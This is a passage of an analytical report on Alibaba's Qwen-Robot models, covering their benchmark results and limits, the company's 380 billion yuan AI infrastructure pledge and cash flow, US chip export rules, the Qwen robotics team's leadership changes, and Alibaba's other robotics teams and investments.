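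*GigaBrain-0.7* (Ye, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a report on a competing model, also provides some outside evidence about RobotManip's design. It compares several ways of connecting the part of a VLA that interprets images to the part that produces movements. In RobotManip, the movement part draws only on the final layer of the image part. A model built this way picked fruit successfully in 40% of attempts and never folded a shirt. A model with connections at every layer succeeded in 88% of attempts at picking fruit and 30% at folding a shirt, but took three times as long to compute each set of movements. Ye and colleagues didn't test RobotManip itself, whose training differs in many other ways, and they had their own design to defend. Still, the result suggests that Alibaba may have given up some skill to make RobotManip faster.

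### The three-fold gain in transfer

Alibaba claims that RobotManip is about three times as good as π0.5 at transferring what it has learned to a different robot. The claim is based on RoboTwin-XE, a simulated test that the Qwen team designed. The team trained both models only on demonstrations from an AgileX ALOHA robot, then had them control three other types of arm. RobotManip succeeded in 23.9% of attempts and π0.5 in 7.5%.

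In that comparison, both models specified where the gripper should go. The team also tested them with a control method in which the model specifies the angle of each joint, and π0.5 reached 9.2% with that method. The gain is 2.6-fold when comparing each model's best result, but only about 1.6-fold when both control the joints (14.5% against 9.2%).

RobotManip's success rate also varied widely between robots. It was 42.9% on an ARX arm, which looks and moves much like the one in the demonstrations, 22.8% on a UR5, and 5.9% on a Franka Panda, which has an extra joint and a longer reach. The team kept the cameras in the same positions for every robot, which favored RobotManip because it describes movements relative to the camera. Its skills might transfer less well for a customer who mounts the cameras elsewhere.

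The advantage over π0.5 is therefore real but depends on the setup, and RobotManip still failed about three times in four.

### Simulated tests and their limits

Most VLA developers report results on two simulated benchmarks, LIBERO and RoboTwin. RobotManip scored 99.2% on LIBERO and 94.0% on the hard version of RoboTwin. But the Qwen team argues that these high scores are not very informative, because the training and test examples come from the same simulated scenes, so a model can succeed by memorizing them.

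To show this, the team trained a version of RobotManip without the large collection of robot and human demonstrations. It had only the general Qwen model's knowledge of pictures and language, plus the benchmark's own examples. This version scored 98.2% on LIBERO, one percentage point less than the full model but more than π0.5's 97.6%.

The difference appeared when the team trained models on RoboTwin scenes with a plain white background and no clutter, then tested them with random backgrounds, lighting, objects and table heights all at once. The version without the extra training fell from 71.6% to 22.6%, while the full model fell only from 73.2% to 62.6%. This is good evidence that the demonstrations help, and a reason to distrust any robotics company that advertises a high score on LIBERO alone.

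The team therefore relied mainly on tests under unfamiliar conditions. These include comparisons with two Nvidia models: GR00T, a VLA for humanoid robots, and Cosmos-Policy, which adapts a video generator to control a robot.

| Test (success rate, %) | RobotManip | π0.5 | Nvidia's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Plus: altered cameras, lighting and layouts | 91.4 | 84.4 | 82.2 (Cosmos-Policy) |
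| RoboTwin-Clean2Rand, hard: all changes at once | 69.4 | 47.9 | 20.7 (GR00T N1.7) |
| RoboTwin-IF: new instructions in similar scenes | 72.2 | 49.6 | 16.6 (GR00T N1.7) |
| RoboCasa365: kitchen tasks | 35.9 | 16.9 | 23.9 (GR00T N1.5) |

RobotManip beat Nvidia's GR00T models by a wide margin, but GR00T isn't an especially strong competitor. GR00T N1.6 ranks 19th on Nvidia's own leaderboard, below several versions of other companies' models. π0.5 was the stronger competitor in three of the four tests.

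The table also makes RobotManip look slightly better than it is, because Alibaba tested two versions and the table shows the better result for each test. The version that receives a record of the robot's recent movements did better in the first two tests, and the version without it did better in the other two. On RoboCasa365, the version with the record scored 33.8%, barely ahead of the 33.2% scored by an earlier model called RLDX-1.

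RobotManip's largest leads over π0.5 came in tests that the Qwen team had designed or adapted. It led by 22.6 points on RoboTwin-IF, which the team created, and by 7.0 on LIBERO-Plus, an outside benchmark. But it also led by 18.5 points on EBench, another outside benchmark, which tests robots that move around indoors. RoboTwin-IF is also useful because it tests whether a model follows instructions. With a stapler and a colored pad on the table, for instance, the instruction may be to press the stapler or to move it onto the pad. A model that has only learned what people usually do with staplers will often get this wrong.

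The kitchen results show that these models are far from generally useful. RobotManip completed 68.6% of basic actions in RoboCasa365 but only 14.9% of longer tasks it had not seen in training, though the latter score was nearly three times the previous best.

### Navigation and video

The *Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report* covers a wider range of tasks than the tests of RobotManip, and Alibaba didn't retrain the model for each benchmark. The eight-billion-parameter version reached the right place in 72.1% of attempts on R2R and 76.5% on RxR, two tests in which a simulated robot follows written directions through a building. NavFoM, an earlier model that also handles several kinds of navigation, scored 10.4 and 12.1 points lower. RobotNav also found the requested object in 75.6% of searches on another benchmark and kept track of a moving target 90.0% of the time on EVT-Bench.

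On NAVSIM, a driving benchmark, RobotNav scored 91.4 out of 100 on a measure that combines safety with progress along the route. The Qwen team describes RobotNav's results across all its benchmarks as "state-of-the-art or competitive", so it didn't get the top result on every one.

With Qwen3.6-Plus as its planner, RobotNav also set records on three benchmarks for answering questions about a building. It improved on the best earlier method by 10.8% on one and 15.4% on another, and needed 77% fewer navigation steps. The planner probably contributed to these results, so RobotNav would likely do worse with a weaker one.

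RobotNav's scores come from simulators and recorded drives, and it has not been through a test comparable to RoboChallenge. Its demonstrations on a real robot dog have no reported success rate.

The evidence for RobotWorld is the weakest of the three. One of its two first places was on the benchmark with 21 samples, where each sample counts for nearly five percentage points. The scores also measure how plausible the videos are, and a plausible video can still be wrong about the details a robot needs, such as when a cup begins to slip.

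### What has happened since June

It is unclear whether RobotManip still leads the generalist track of RoboChallenge. On other benchmarks, newer models now hold the top places. *HexaShell*, a paper from October 2026, lists leading entries that include Awomo-0.5I, minionx and Axiom-0 on RoboCasa365, and GO-3 Nano Preview, PrismWAM and PICA-WAM on RoboTwin 2.0. RobotManip isn't among them, although four months earlier Alibaba had reported the best result to date on RoboCasa365. Either the newer models have overtaken it or Alibaba never submitted it to those leaderboards.

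A newer benchmark, RoboDojo, tests models in simulation and on real robots. *RoboDojo* (2026) describes 18 real tasks on three types of robot, with ten attempts at each, and includes results from expert human operators for comparison. On 30 October, the top three entries in the benchmark's simulation ranking, excluding HexaShell's own system, were Q0-Preview, GO-3 Nano Preview and PyRUA-Lean.

Unlike RobotManip, PyRUA-Lean is an agent, in which a general AI model controls the robot by writing code or calling software tools and needs no training on recordings of robot movements. Such agents have improved quickly in 2026. On LIBERO-PRO, another altered version of LIBERO, the best VLA on the leaderboard has a success rate of 53%. The agent ASPIRE reached 96.0% with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 98.8% with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. ASPIRE's tests covered only some of the changes that the VLAs faced,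 so the gap may be smaller than these figures suggest, but it is unlikely to disappear.

VLAs still have an advantage in precise work. *Auriga Technical Report* (November 2026) presents an agent that succeeded in 57.74% of attempts on RoboDojo's simulated tasks. It outperformed every other leading entry on tasks that require memory or involve unfamiliar conditions. But GO-3 Nano Preview, a model trained to produce movements, beat it by 32 points out of 100 on precision and by 6 on long tasks.

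These results have mixed implications for Alibaba. If general models can control robots well by themselves, a specialized model such as RobotManip becomes less valuable, and the companies with the best general models gain an advantage in robotics. But some RoboDojo entries combine the two approaches, using an agent to direct a trained movement model. Alibaba's robots already navigate this way, and RobotManip could be the movement model for tasks that need a precise grip.

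## The 380 billion yuan pledge and what it pays for

Alibaba's 380 billion yuan programme pays for data centres, servers and chips. The company doesn't appear to have set any of the money aside for robots, so the link with Qwen-Robot is indirect. Robot companies that use the models might rent more computing from Alibaba Cloud. Alibaba has so far spent faster than it promised, but in November 2026 Wu warned that the company might scale back its plans because of new American export rules.

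### What Alibaba promised

On 24 February 2025, Alibaba (2025) announced that it would invest at least 380 billion yuan, then about $53 billion, in cloud computing and AI infrastructure over the next three years. The announcement doesn't divide the sum by year, country or type of equipment. EqualOcean's *Alibaba Announces CNY 380 Bn Investment in Cloud and AI* describes the purpose slightly more specifically, as "cloud and AI hardware infrastructure". Hardware spending wouldn't normally include Qwen researchers' salaries, advertising for the Qwen app or a stake in a robot company.

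Alibaba also said that the sum exceeded everything it had spent on AI and cloud computing in the previous ten years, but it didn't give the earlier total. ChainCatcher's *Alibaba CEO Wu Yongming announced that over 380 billion yuan will be invested* puts that total at about 300 billion yuan, citing the state-run newspaper *Global Times*.

Alibaba had made a similar pledge in 2020, promising 200 billion yuan over three years, or about 67 billion a year (Huang, 2020, *Alibaba will invest $28 billion in the cloud*). The new programme averages 127 billion a year, nearly twice as much. If Alibaba kept the 2020 promise, it spent about two thirds of the decade's 300 billion in those three years. But it may have spent less than it promised, or the two figures may not cover the same things.

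### Spending so far

Spread evenly over three years, 380 billion yuan is about 31.7 billion a quarter. The table compares that pace with Alibaba's capital expenditure, the money it spends on long-lived assets, in the June and September quarters of 2025 and 2026. Free cash flow is roughly the cash the business brings in minus capital expenditure. The figures come from Alibaba's June-quarter results, 东方财富网's *阿里巴巴：截至2026年9月30日止季度 资本支出504.77亿元* (2026) and, for cash flow in the September quarters, 凤凰网's *AI生意正火，阿里却被迫重新盘算未来* (2026).

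| Quarter (billion yuan) | Capital expenditure | Compared with an even pace | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | 38.7 | +7.0 | −18.8 |
| July–September 2025 | 31.5 | −0.2 | −21.8 |
| April–June 2026 | 67.7 | +36.0 | −44.7 |
| July–September 2026 | 50.5 | +18.8 | −34.5 |

Alibaba spent 188.3 billion yuan in these four quarters. Spending the pledge evenly from April 2025 would have required 190 billion by the end of September 2026, so Alibaba had almost kept pace even without counting its spending from October 2025 to March 2026. If it spent only 31.5 billion in each of those two quarters, the total would be about 251 billion, two thirds of the pledge in half the time. At the latest quarterly rate, Alibaba would then pass 380 billion in the second quarter of 2027, more than six months early.

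The calculation slightly overstates Alibaba's AI and cloud spending, because capital expenditure covers the whole group and can include things like warehouses. In Alibaba's results for the September quarter of 2025, the finance chief, Toby Xu, put spending on AI and cloud infrastructure alone at about 120 billion yuan over four quarters, a little below the pledged rate. Most of the acceleration came later. The group spent 118 billion yuan in the two quarters from April to September 2026.

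Higher spending also doesn't buy proportionally more computing power. Alibaba attributes the jump in its June-quarter spending partly to the timing of its purchases and partly to higher prices for chip components. It also bought more CPUs because it expects customers to use more AI agents. 东方财富网 lists the same reasons for the 60% rise in the September quarter, along with a faster expansion of computing capacity. Some of that rise therefore went to higher prices for the same equipment.

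### From a larger plan to a possible cut

During the first year, Alibaba consistently signalled that it would spend more than it had pledged. In September 2025, Wu told the company's annual cloud conference in Hangzhou that Alibaba would add to the 380 billion yuan, but he didn't give a new total. On the results call that November, according to a summary by MarketBeat (2025), management said the figure might be "on the low side", cited supply constraints and said the return on the spending was hard to quantify. MarketBeat labels the summary as AI-generated and possibly wrong, so it is weaker evidence than Alibaba's filings.

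None of this amounts to an official revision. 饶 still gives the programme's size as more than 380 billion yuan in November 2026.

By then Alibaba also had a goal of operating more than 20 gigawatts of data centres worldwide by 2032. Companies describe computing capacity in gigawatts, a unit of electrical power, because electricity use grows with the number of chips. On 19 November 2026, Wu said that Alibaba might lower this goal and that capital expenditure might fall somewhat, according to 钛媒体's *吴泳铭：建设超过20GW规模全球数据中心的目标可能下调*. He attributed this to changes in governments' policies on computing.

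On the same call, Wu said that Alibaba would invest most heavily in 2027 and the first half of 2028. The two statements are compatible if Alibaba cuts a plan that runs to 2032 but still spends more in those 18 months than it does now. Alibaba would probably still meet its original pledge even after a large cut. If it halved its latest quarterly spending to about 26 billion yuan from October 2026, it would still reach 380 billion by the end of 2027, on the same assumption about the winter quarters.

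### Where the money comes from

Online shopping still brings in most of the profit. In the September quarter of 2026, the e-commerce group earned 38.9 billion yuan in adjusted operating profit, less than Alibaba's capital expenditure. Its core business, the fees and commissions that merchants on Taobao and Tmall pay, is barely growing. According to 凤凰网, this revenue fell by 5%, or rose by 1% after adjusting for a change in how Alibaba accounts for subsidies.

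Net profit for the quarter was 64.4 billion yuan, more than three times the year before. But interest and investment gains came to 73.3 billion, mostly from increases in the market value of Alibaba's shareholdings. Alibaba can't spend those increases on servers until it sells the shares. Excluding these gains and other unusual items, profit was 19.9 billion yuan. That was 92% higher than a year earlier, when Alibaba was spending heavily on subsidies for food delivery and fast retail, but about 25% below what analysts had expected.

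The business hasn't brought in enough cash to cover the investment. Alibaba (2026) reported positive free cash flow of 11.3 billion yuan in the December quarter of 2025, but the June and September quarters of 2026 together had an outflow of 79.1 billion yuan. In August 2026, Alibaba raised HK$80 billion (roughly 69 billion yuan) by selling new shares. 饶 reports that all the proceeds are for AI, mainly infrastructure.

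Selling shares avoids interest payments but leaves existing shareholders with a smaller part of the company. 凤凰网 calculates that the average number of shares in the September quarter was 3.1% higher than a year earlier. Another sale would dilute shareholders more now because Alibaba's Hong Kong share price fell from HK$141.77 at the end of 2025 to about HK$82 on 20 November 2026. Raising HK$80 billion would take about 970 million new shares at the November price, compared with 564 million at the end-2025 price.

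Alibaba is in no immediate danger of running out of money. It had 487.9 billion yuan in cash and other liquid investments at the end of September, before subtracting its debts. Wu expects cash flow to turn positive in the second half of 2028. If the outflow stayed at 34.5 billion yuan a quarter until then, Alibaba would use about half of that reserve, though the heavier investment Wu expects in 2027 could increase the outflow. Xu sounded more cautious than Wu, saying in 信報's *9988業績丨阿里巴巴第二季經調整盈利增92%* that Alibaba will invest prudently according to market conditions and try to make free cash flow positive as early as possible.

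### What the cloud business earns

The growth of the cloud business is the best evidence that the programme is working. Its revenue rose by 36% in the December quarter of 2025, 45% in the June quarter of 2026 and 53% in the September quarter. The last two figures include T-Head, so they aren't strictly comparable with the first, but growth is clearly speeding up. Telecompaper's *Alibaba revenue jumps 10% in September quarter on AI cloud growth* reports that revenue from customers outside the group rose by 64%. Excluding sales of computing equipment, which can be one-off, recurring revenue from these customers rose by 67%.

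AI accounts for a growing part of this. Revenue from AI-related products rose 45%, from 12.4 billion yuan in the June quarter to 17.9 billion in the September quarter, when it made up 29% of the segment's revenue. The whole segment earned an adjusted operating profit of 8.8 billion yuan, or 14.5% of revenue, up from about 12% in the June quarter.

That profit doesn't yet reflect the full cost of the new equipment. A company that buys a server spreads its cost over several years as depreciation, so most of what Alibaba bought in 2026 will reduce profits later. The gap between Alibaba's published measures of group profit before and after depreciation widened from 6.9 billion yuan in the June quarter of 2025 to 11.8 billion in the June quarter of 2026. It will keep widening, since the group bought 67.7 billion yuan of assets in the latter quarter alone. Wu said when announcing the pledge that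 the construction would affect depreciation for a time.

Wu has also said that Alibaba can recover the cost of its AI computing within three years, 饶 reports. To recover the 118 billion yuan it spent from April to September 2026, the group would need about 39 billion yuan a year in cash. In the September quarter, the cloud segment earned profits at an annual rate of 35 billion yuan after depreciation, which a payback calculation would add back. The claim is plausible, but much of the segment's profit comes from older equipment, and Alibaba doesn't report how much it earns from the new equipment.

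Alibaba aims for more than $100 billion (about 670 billion yuan at recent exchange rates) in annual cloud revenue from outside customers in 2030, with a profit margin of 20%. The cloud segment's revenue, including sales to other parts of Alibaba, was running at 244 billion yuan a year in the September quarter, so it would have to grow by at least 29% a year to reach the target.

Wu now expects cloud revenue to grow by 30% to 45% next year. 凤凰网, citing a transcript of the call, reports that Wu expects growth to return to more than 50% in 2028. Even 30% growth next year would keep the 2030 target achievable, if the company can get enough chips.

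### American export rules and Alibaba's own chips

American rules already stopped Alibaba from buying the most advanced AI chips directly, but it could rent them in other countries. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department moved to restrict this too. According to 凤凰网, any data centre in the world that might provide computing to companies from China and other restricted countries would need a licence to acquire high-end AI chips and servers. Data centres already serving such companies would have 90 days to get one.

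The rules may not be final. 凤凰网 treats them as new regulations, while EconoTimes' *Alibaba Faces Proposed U.S. Chip Curbs as Cloud Growth Comes Into Focus* (2026) calls them a draft. If they are a draft, the department could still soften them, and Wu's lower growth forecast might prove too cautious.

Alibaba plans to replace many of the missing chips with its own. By the June quarter, T-Head's Zhenwu chips had more than 650 outside customers through Alibaba Cloud, in over 20 industries including autonomous driving. In September 2026, T-Head announced a newer chip, the Zhenwu V900, for commercial release in the first quarter of 2027. Wu expects Alibaba's new generation of chips to enter mass production in stages during 2027 and 2028. Caixin's *阿里受芯片管制下调短期云业务增速预期* (2026) reports that Alibaba expects T-Head to supply most of its additional AI computing after 2027 and will invest heavily to expand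 production.

"Domestic computing power is developing faster than we expected," Wu said on the call, according to Yicai Global's *China's Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* (2026). Wu expects it to become the cloud business's main source of growth. T-Head has also filed confidentially for a stock market listing, which could bring in outside money to expand.

None of this helps much in the next few months. Until T-Head can produce the new chips in volume, Alibaba may be unable to buy as many chips as it has money for. Analysts at the Japanese bank Mizuho, cited by 凤凰网, expect the rules to slow cloud growth in the year to March 2028, but regard this as a delay. They also say a shortage could support Alibaba's prices and profit margins.

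Alibaba's Chinese rivals face the same shortage. *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat, is also turning to Chinese chips. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, admitted that the company would now need longer to train its next AI model. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, competes with both in AI and cloud computing, but it is private and doesn't publish quarterly accounts that would allow the same comparison.

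### Qwen-Robot's share of the spending

Alibaba doesn't appear to have disclosed a budget for robotics, within or outside the 380 billion yuan. None of the four segments in its accounts has a separate line for robots. The section on models in its June-quarter results lists language, coding, video, audio, image and music models but doesn't mention Qwen-Robot, which came out two weeks before the quarter ended.

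The Qwen team's costs presumably fall under AI Labs and Applications. Revenue and losses there imply total costs of about 15 billion yuan in the September quarter, but these include the computing behind the Qwen app and its office agent. It isn't possible to tell how much of the total went to robotics.

Training the models probably cost very little by comparison. The largest version of Qwen-RobotNav took 2,816 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100 chips, or about 56,000 yuan at an assumed rental price of 20 yuan (about $3) an hour. Alibaba's capital expenditure in the September quarter averaged about 6,300 yuan a second, so the training run cost about as much as nine seconds of it. The estimate leaves out salaries, failed experiments and the other two models, including RobotWorld, which is much larger and must have needed far more computing. But even a hundred times the RobotNav figure would equal only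 about 15 minutes of Alibaba's capital expenditure.

The programme gave the Qwen team access to data centres, but Alibaba would have built them even without Qwen-Robot. If the models matter to the programme, it is because they might bring customers.

### Would robot models bring in cloud customers?

In the February 2025 announcement, Wu predicted that AI would reshape industries by replicating physical as well as intellectual labour. The announcement also included a forecast that cloud networks would process and distribute a growing share of the data AI produces. Together, these predictions suggest that if robots do much of the world's physical work and depend on AI models in data centres, a company that rents out data centres should benefit.

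For Qwen-Robot to contribute to this, three things have to be true:

- Robot companies adopt the models.
- They run or retrain them on Alibaba Cloud.
- They use enough computing to matter to a business of Alibaba's size.

The pilot tests in June show some interest in adopting Qwen-Robot, but Alibaba hasn't reported any results. Robotics firms already buy Alibaba's AI-related cloud products, but those that rent servers to train their own models or run another company's would be customers without Qwen-Robot. The argument that Qwen-Robot brings in cloud business depends on firms having joined Alibaba Cloud, or spent more there, because of the models.

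RobotManip's results could attract some developers. A small manufacturer of two-armed robots might well prefer retraining it to building a model from scratch. But developers can choose from several competing models, and newer ones now lead some of the benchmarks on which RobotManip did well.

**Running the models on Alibaba Cloud.** The main objection is that two of the three models are small. A model with four billion parameters takes up about eight gigabytes at the usual two bytes per parameter, so it fits on a good graphics card. RobotNav has already run at that size on a robot dog's onboard computer. After buying that computer from Nvidia, the dog's owner would pay Alibaba nothing for computing.

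A customer that preferred to run the model on a server wouldn't have to use Alibaba's, either. With the weights, it could run the model in its own factory or on Tencent's cloud. Alibaba can prevent this by keeping the weights private and selling access, but developers may then choose a model they can download and alter. Distributing its robot models more freely will probably attract more users, but it will also give them less reason to use Alibaba's cloud.

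The same problem is much milder for Alibaba's largest models. The open-weight Qwen3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters, 600 times as many as the Qwen model inside RobotManip. Few companies own machines that can run it, so most that want to use it will rent computing, and giving it away can therefore bring customers to Alibaba's cloud. In August 2026, Alibaba Cloud began offering groups of T-Head chips that can run models of more than two trillion parameters.

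Robots could still use the cloud for other parts of the work. A planner like the one in the green umbrella demonstration is usually too large to run on a robot. The robot would send it text and images each time it needed a new decision, and Alibaba could charge for processing them, though a customer could pair RobotNav with another company's planner. RobotWorld also needs servers, and a firm that used it to produce thousands of hours of training video could spend a lot on computing, but the value of such video is still unproven.

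By a rough calculation, 10,000 robots running RobotManip on Alibaba Cloud would add less than 0.6% to Alibaba's revenue from AI-related cloud products. This assumes that each robot runs for 2,000 hours a year, about the working hours of one employee, and has a data-centre chip to itself at 20 yuan an hour. Each robot would then bring in 40,000 yuan a year, and all 10,000 would bring in 400 million. Alibaba's AI-related cloud products were earning at a rate of about 72 billion yuan a year in the September quarter.

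The assumptions are also generous. RobotManip sends movements in batches, which leaves the chip idle between requests, so several robots could probably share one. If four did, Alibaba would need 40,000 robots to earn the same 400 million yuan. The revenue would become noticeable only with hundreds of thousands of robots in use every working day.

Training could add more to Alibaba's cloud business than daily use, especially from companies that build large models from their own recordings. Carmakers are a better prospect for this than humanoid makers, since the autonomous driving industry already uses T-Head's chips. If carmakers adopt Qwen-Drive-1.0, the driving model Alibaba released in September, it may therefore do more for the cloud business than the June suite.

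Wu says that demand for computing still exceeds supply. While a cloud company has nearly all its chips rented out, a new robotics customer mostly takes the place of another. Alibaba might earn a little more if the new customer pays a higher price, but its revenue depends mainly on how many chips it can get.

This could change once T-Head's production increases in 2027 and 2028. Alibaba would then have to keep many more machines in use, and as 饶 points out, the return on its investment depends on how fully customers use them. If robots are in wide use by then, companies that started with Qwen models in 2026 might become valuable customers. For now, chip supply limits the growth of Alibaba's cloud business far more than a lack of robots does.

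## Alibaba's other robotics teams and investments

At least five teams in and around Alibaba work on AI for robots. The Qwen team made Qwen-Robot, and a second team in the same laboratory has worked on similar models. DAMO Academy, Amap and Ant Group have their own models. Alibaba and Ant have also invested in several robotics startups, some of which compete with Qwen-Robot. Lin Junyang (Justin Lin), who started the Qwen robotics team, left Alibaba three months before Qwen-Robot launched and now runs a company that plans to build AI for the physical world.

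### How the Qwen robotics team began

Lin joined DAMO Academy in 2019 after a master's degree in linguistics at Peking University, and later became Qwen's technical lead. On 8 October 2025, Lin announced on X that Qwen had set up a "small team for robotics and embodied AI", according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba's Qwen Technology Lead Sets Up In-House Robot AI Team* (2025). Lin argued that models for text and images were becoming agents that use tools and memory to work through long tasks. "They should definitely step from the virtual world to the physical world," Lin wrote, as quoted by TechNode. The green umbrella errand, in which a general Qwen model used RobotNav as a tool, follows this idea closely.

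Many Chinese embodied-AI companies were already building on Qwen's open models for text and images, according to Geopolitechs' *Inside the Stepping Down of Qwen's Tech Lead*, an English account of reporting by the Chinese outlets LatePost and 36Kr. By making its own robot models, the Qwen team began to compete with some of these companies.

The team was no longer very small by June 2026. The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* credits 37 people and the *Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report* credits 35, with 33 names in both. Essentially one group of 39 people therefore produced both models, though the lists include senior managers and researchers who probably spent most of their time on other things.

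Both reports list Lin as a core contributor. Lin was at Alibaba for nearly five of the eight months between the announcement of the team and the launch, so the credit is plausible, but the lists don't show each person's role.

### Lin's departure

Lin resigned on the afternoon of 3 March 2026 and posted on X shortly after midnight: "me stepping down. bye my beloved qwen." Caixin's *Alibaba's AI Model Chief Resigns* (2026) reports that Yu Bowen, who ran post-training (the later stages of training, which shape how a model behaves), resigned the same day as Lin. Hui Binyuan, who worked on Qwen's coding models, had left in January and joined Meta. *Qwen AI Head Quits, Taking Alibaba's Top AI Staff Departures to Three* (Zhang, 2026) notes that Lin named no successor.

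Lin gave no public reason for leaving. The most likely one is a reorganisation of Tongyi Lab, which housed Qwen. TechNode's *Qwen technical lead Lin Junyang leaves Alibaba, sources say* (2026) mentions plans to rearrange the lab's model teams, and Geopolitechs gives the details. Under Lin, Qwen had its own people for each stage of training and for language, images and code. The lab planned to split them into separate teams by stage and type of model, then merge these with matching teams elsewhere in the lab. Lin would have managed fewer people. Lin had also argued for a year that people on different stages of training should work more closely together.

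People at Alibaba also disagreed about what Qwen was for. Its free models had won it a strong reputation abroad, but some asked whether giving them away reduced the company's income from selling access. LatePost's sources added that some executives considered Qwen3.5, released in February, a "half-finished product". RobotManip is built on a model from that generation.

Rumours circulated that Alibaba had forced Lin out. KrASIA's *Alibaba scrambles after sudden departure of Qwen tech lead* reports that 36Kr confirmed the resignation and that Lin had not settled the details with Alibaba by the next day. This makes a dismissal unlikely, although someone whose job is about to shrink may feel they have little choice but to resign.

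Alibaba called an emergency meeting for the lab at about one o'clock on 4 March. Its head of personnel, Jiang Fang, told staff that the company was expanding the team and admitted that it had explained the changes badly. Wu Yongming, the chief executive, said, "I should have known about this earlier." The next day, Wu promised to keep publishing open models, spend more on AI research and set up a group to support work on foundation models, according to headlines on the Chinese technology site DoNews. Lin said goodbye to Alibaba on 7 March.

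One investor told 36Kr that Qwen could lose six months to a year if the whole group left. Its robotics work, at least, was not delayed that long. The team published Qwen-VLA in late May, the three Qwen-Robot models in June and a driving model in September. Much of the work on Qwen-VLA must have begun under Lin, but the driving model came six months after the resignation.

In August 2026, Lin announced Pragmatik Labs, a Shanghai company that plans to build agents for office work and physical environments. Dina (2026), in *Qwen lead starts Pragmatik Labs with Shanghai state money*, reports that the venture capital firms Gaorong and HSG led the investment and that Alibaba's rival Tencent also took part. A 10 billion yuan fund financed entirely by the Shanghai government invested as well. In May, DoNews had reported a target valuation of $2 billion. Pragmatik could compete directly with the team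 Lin started, but it has not yet shown a robot model.

### Who leads the team now

Alibaba doesn't appear to have named a head of robotics at Qwen, but Xiong-Hui Chen probably runs the work from day to day, judging by the two technical reports. Chen is the only project lead on RobotManip and shares the role on RobotNav with Jiazhao Zhang and Gengze Zhou. Chen and Chenfei Wu are also corresponding authors of both reports.

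Dayiheng Liu, whom The Information names as head of Qwen's language models, is also a core contributor to both reports. Liu spoke for the Qwen staff at the March meeting and questioned Alibaba's executives about the reorganisation. Liu's new job doesn't necessarily include robotics. Zhou Hao, a former Google DeepMind researcher, took over Yu's work on post-training and isn't in either report's author list.

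### Parallel models

Geopolitechs reports that while Lin's team was developing VLAs, another team in Tongyi Lab, led by Xu Zhuhong, was doing similar work. Xu's name isn't in either of the Qwen reports, so the two teams had probably not merged their robotics work by June. It is unclear whether Xu's team has released a model.

Alibaba's DAMO Academy was working on robot models before Qwen had a robotics team. It published the vision-language-action model RynnVLA-001 in August 2025 and RynnBrain in February 2026, both with open weights. Particle.news' *Alibaba Unveils Qwen‑Robot Suite and RynnBrain to Power Physical AI* wrongly presents RynnBrain as part of the June Qwen-Robot launch.

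RynnBrain mainly identifies objects, works out where they are and decides what the robot should do next. In DAMO's demonstration, a robot used it to sort fruit into a basket. A developer could in principle pair it with RobotManip, so that RynnBrain chose the fruit and RobotManip moved the arm, but Alibaba's own demonstrations of RobotManip used Qwen-Omni instead of RynnBrain.

The computer vision laboratory at Amap, Alibaba's mapping service, has two models, ABot-M0 for robot arms and ABot-N0 for navigation. Both appeared in February 2026, four months before Qwen-Robot. Amap promised to release the code for ABot-M0, but it is less clear how much of ABot-N0 outsiders can use.

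ABot-N0 handles most of the same tasks as RobotNav. The main difference is in memory. ABot-N0 always keeps a sliding window of recent images, which the Qwen team criticises as too rigid, while RobotNav's memory settings are adjustable.

The Qwen team compared the two models in its report, and neither was better on every test. RobotNav was better at following directions. When following a moving person, RobotNav stayed with the target for more of the time, but Amap's ABot-N0 completed more runs successfully (86.9% against 78.6%). ABot-N0 was also slightly better at finding kinds of objects absent from its training, though it had the help of cameras facing in all directions, while RobotNav used only one camera.

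**Ant Group.** Ant's robotics company, Robbyant (蚂蚁灵波), showed its humanoid robot, R1, in September 2025. In January 2026, it released a series of open models, including LingBot-VLA, which controls robot arms, and LingBot-World, a world model. Ant had open counterparts to two of the three Qwen-Robot models almost five months before Alibaba's launch.

Ant trained LingBot-VLA on about 20,000 hours of recordings from real two-armed robots. RobotManip's training data included about 11,400 hours of robot recordings, some of them simulated. The Qwen team made up the shortfall with synthetic recordings. Ant's recordings would have been very useful to the Qwen team, but Ant is a separate company, so Alibaba can't use them without its agreement.

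### Shares in robotics companies

The largest investment with a clear figure is in X Square Robot, a Shenzhen startup. TechNode reports that Alibaba Cloud led X Square's $140 million funding round in September 2025, a month before Lin announced the Qwen robotics team. Digital Watch's *Alibaba's Qwen lab launches robotics unit to drive embodied AI* also lists Unitree among Alibaba's robotics investments. The table lists other rounds in which Alibaba or Ant reportedly took part.

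| Company | Investor | Date | Size of the whole round |
|---|---|---|---|
| LimX Dynamics | Alibaba | July 2024 | Not disclosed |
| Galaxea AI | Ant | February 2025 | About 300 million yuan |
| Unitree | Alibaba and Ant | June 2025 | Not officially disclosed |
| X Square Robot | Alibaba Cloud | September 2025 | About $140 million |
| Dexmal | Alibaba | November 2025 | Several hundred million yuan |

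There is no clear evidence that either company owns part of Galbot, another Chinese humanoid maker.

Funding announcements usually give the round's total but not the amount each investor paid, so the table can't show how much Alibaba has spent or what share of each company it owns. Even if Alibaba Cloud had provided all of X Square's $140 million (about 1 billion yuan), that would have been less than two days of Alibaba's capital expenditure at the rate of the September quarter of 2026.

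X Square and Dexmal develop their own models for controlling robots. Dexmal's DM0 was the runner-up to RobotManip on RoboChallenge's generalist track. Unitree and LimX are better known for robot bodies, and Qwen-Robot could be a useful product for them.

Alibaba's rivals have invested in some of the same companies. Tencent joined the same Unitree round, and ByteDance later invested in X Square. A stake therefore doesn't give Alibaba exclusive access to a startup's robots or recordings, or oblige the startup to use Qwen.

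### A hedge or duplicated work?

A company that isn't sure which approach to robotics will succeed has good reason to try several. VLAs, world models and general agents are all improving quickly, and the leaders on robot benchmarks can change within months. The computing for several teams also costs Alibaba little, since training a model like RobotNav costs very little compared with what the group spends on data centres. If X Square's approach proves better than Qwen's, Alibaba can still profit from its shares in X Square.

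Some Chinese technology companies set up this kind of competition deliberately. ByteDance's AI division, for example, runs what Geopolitechs calls a "horse-race" system, in which different teams work on the same problem. But there is no sign that Alibaba planned its robotics teams this way. In March, Tongyi Lab was trying to merge teams that did similar work, which suggests its managers saw the overlap as a problem.

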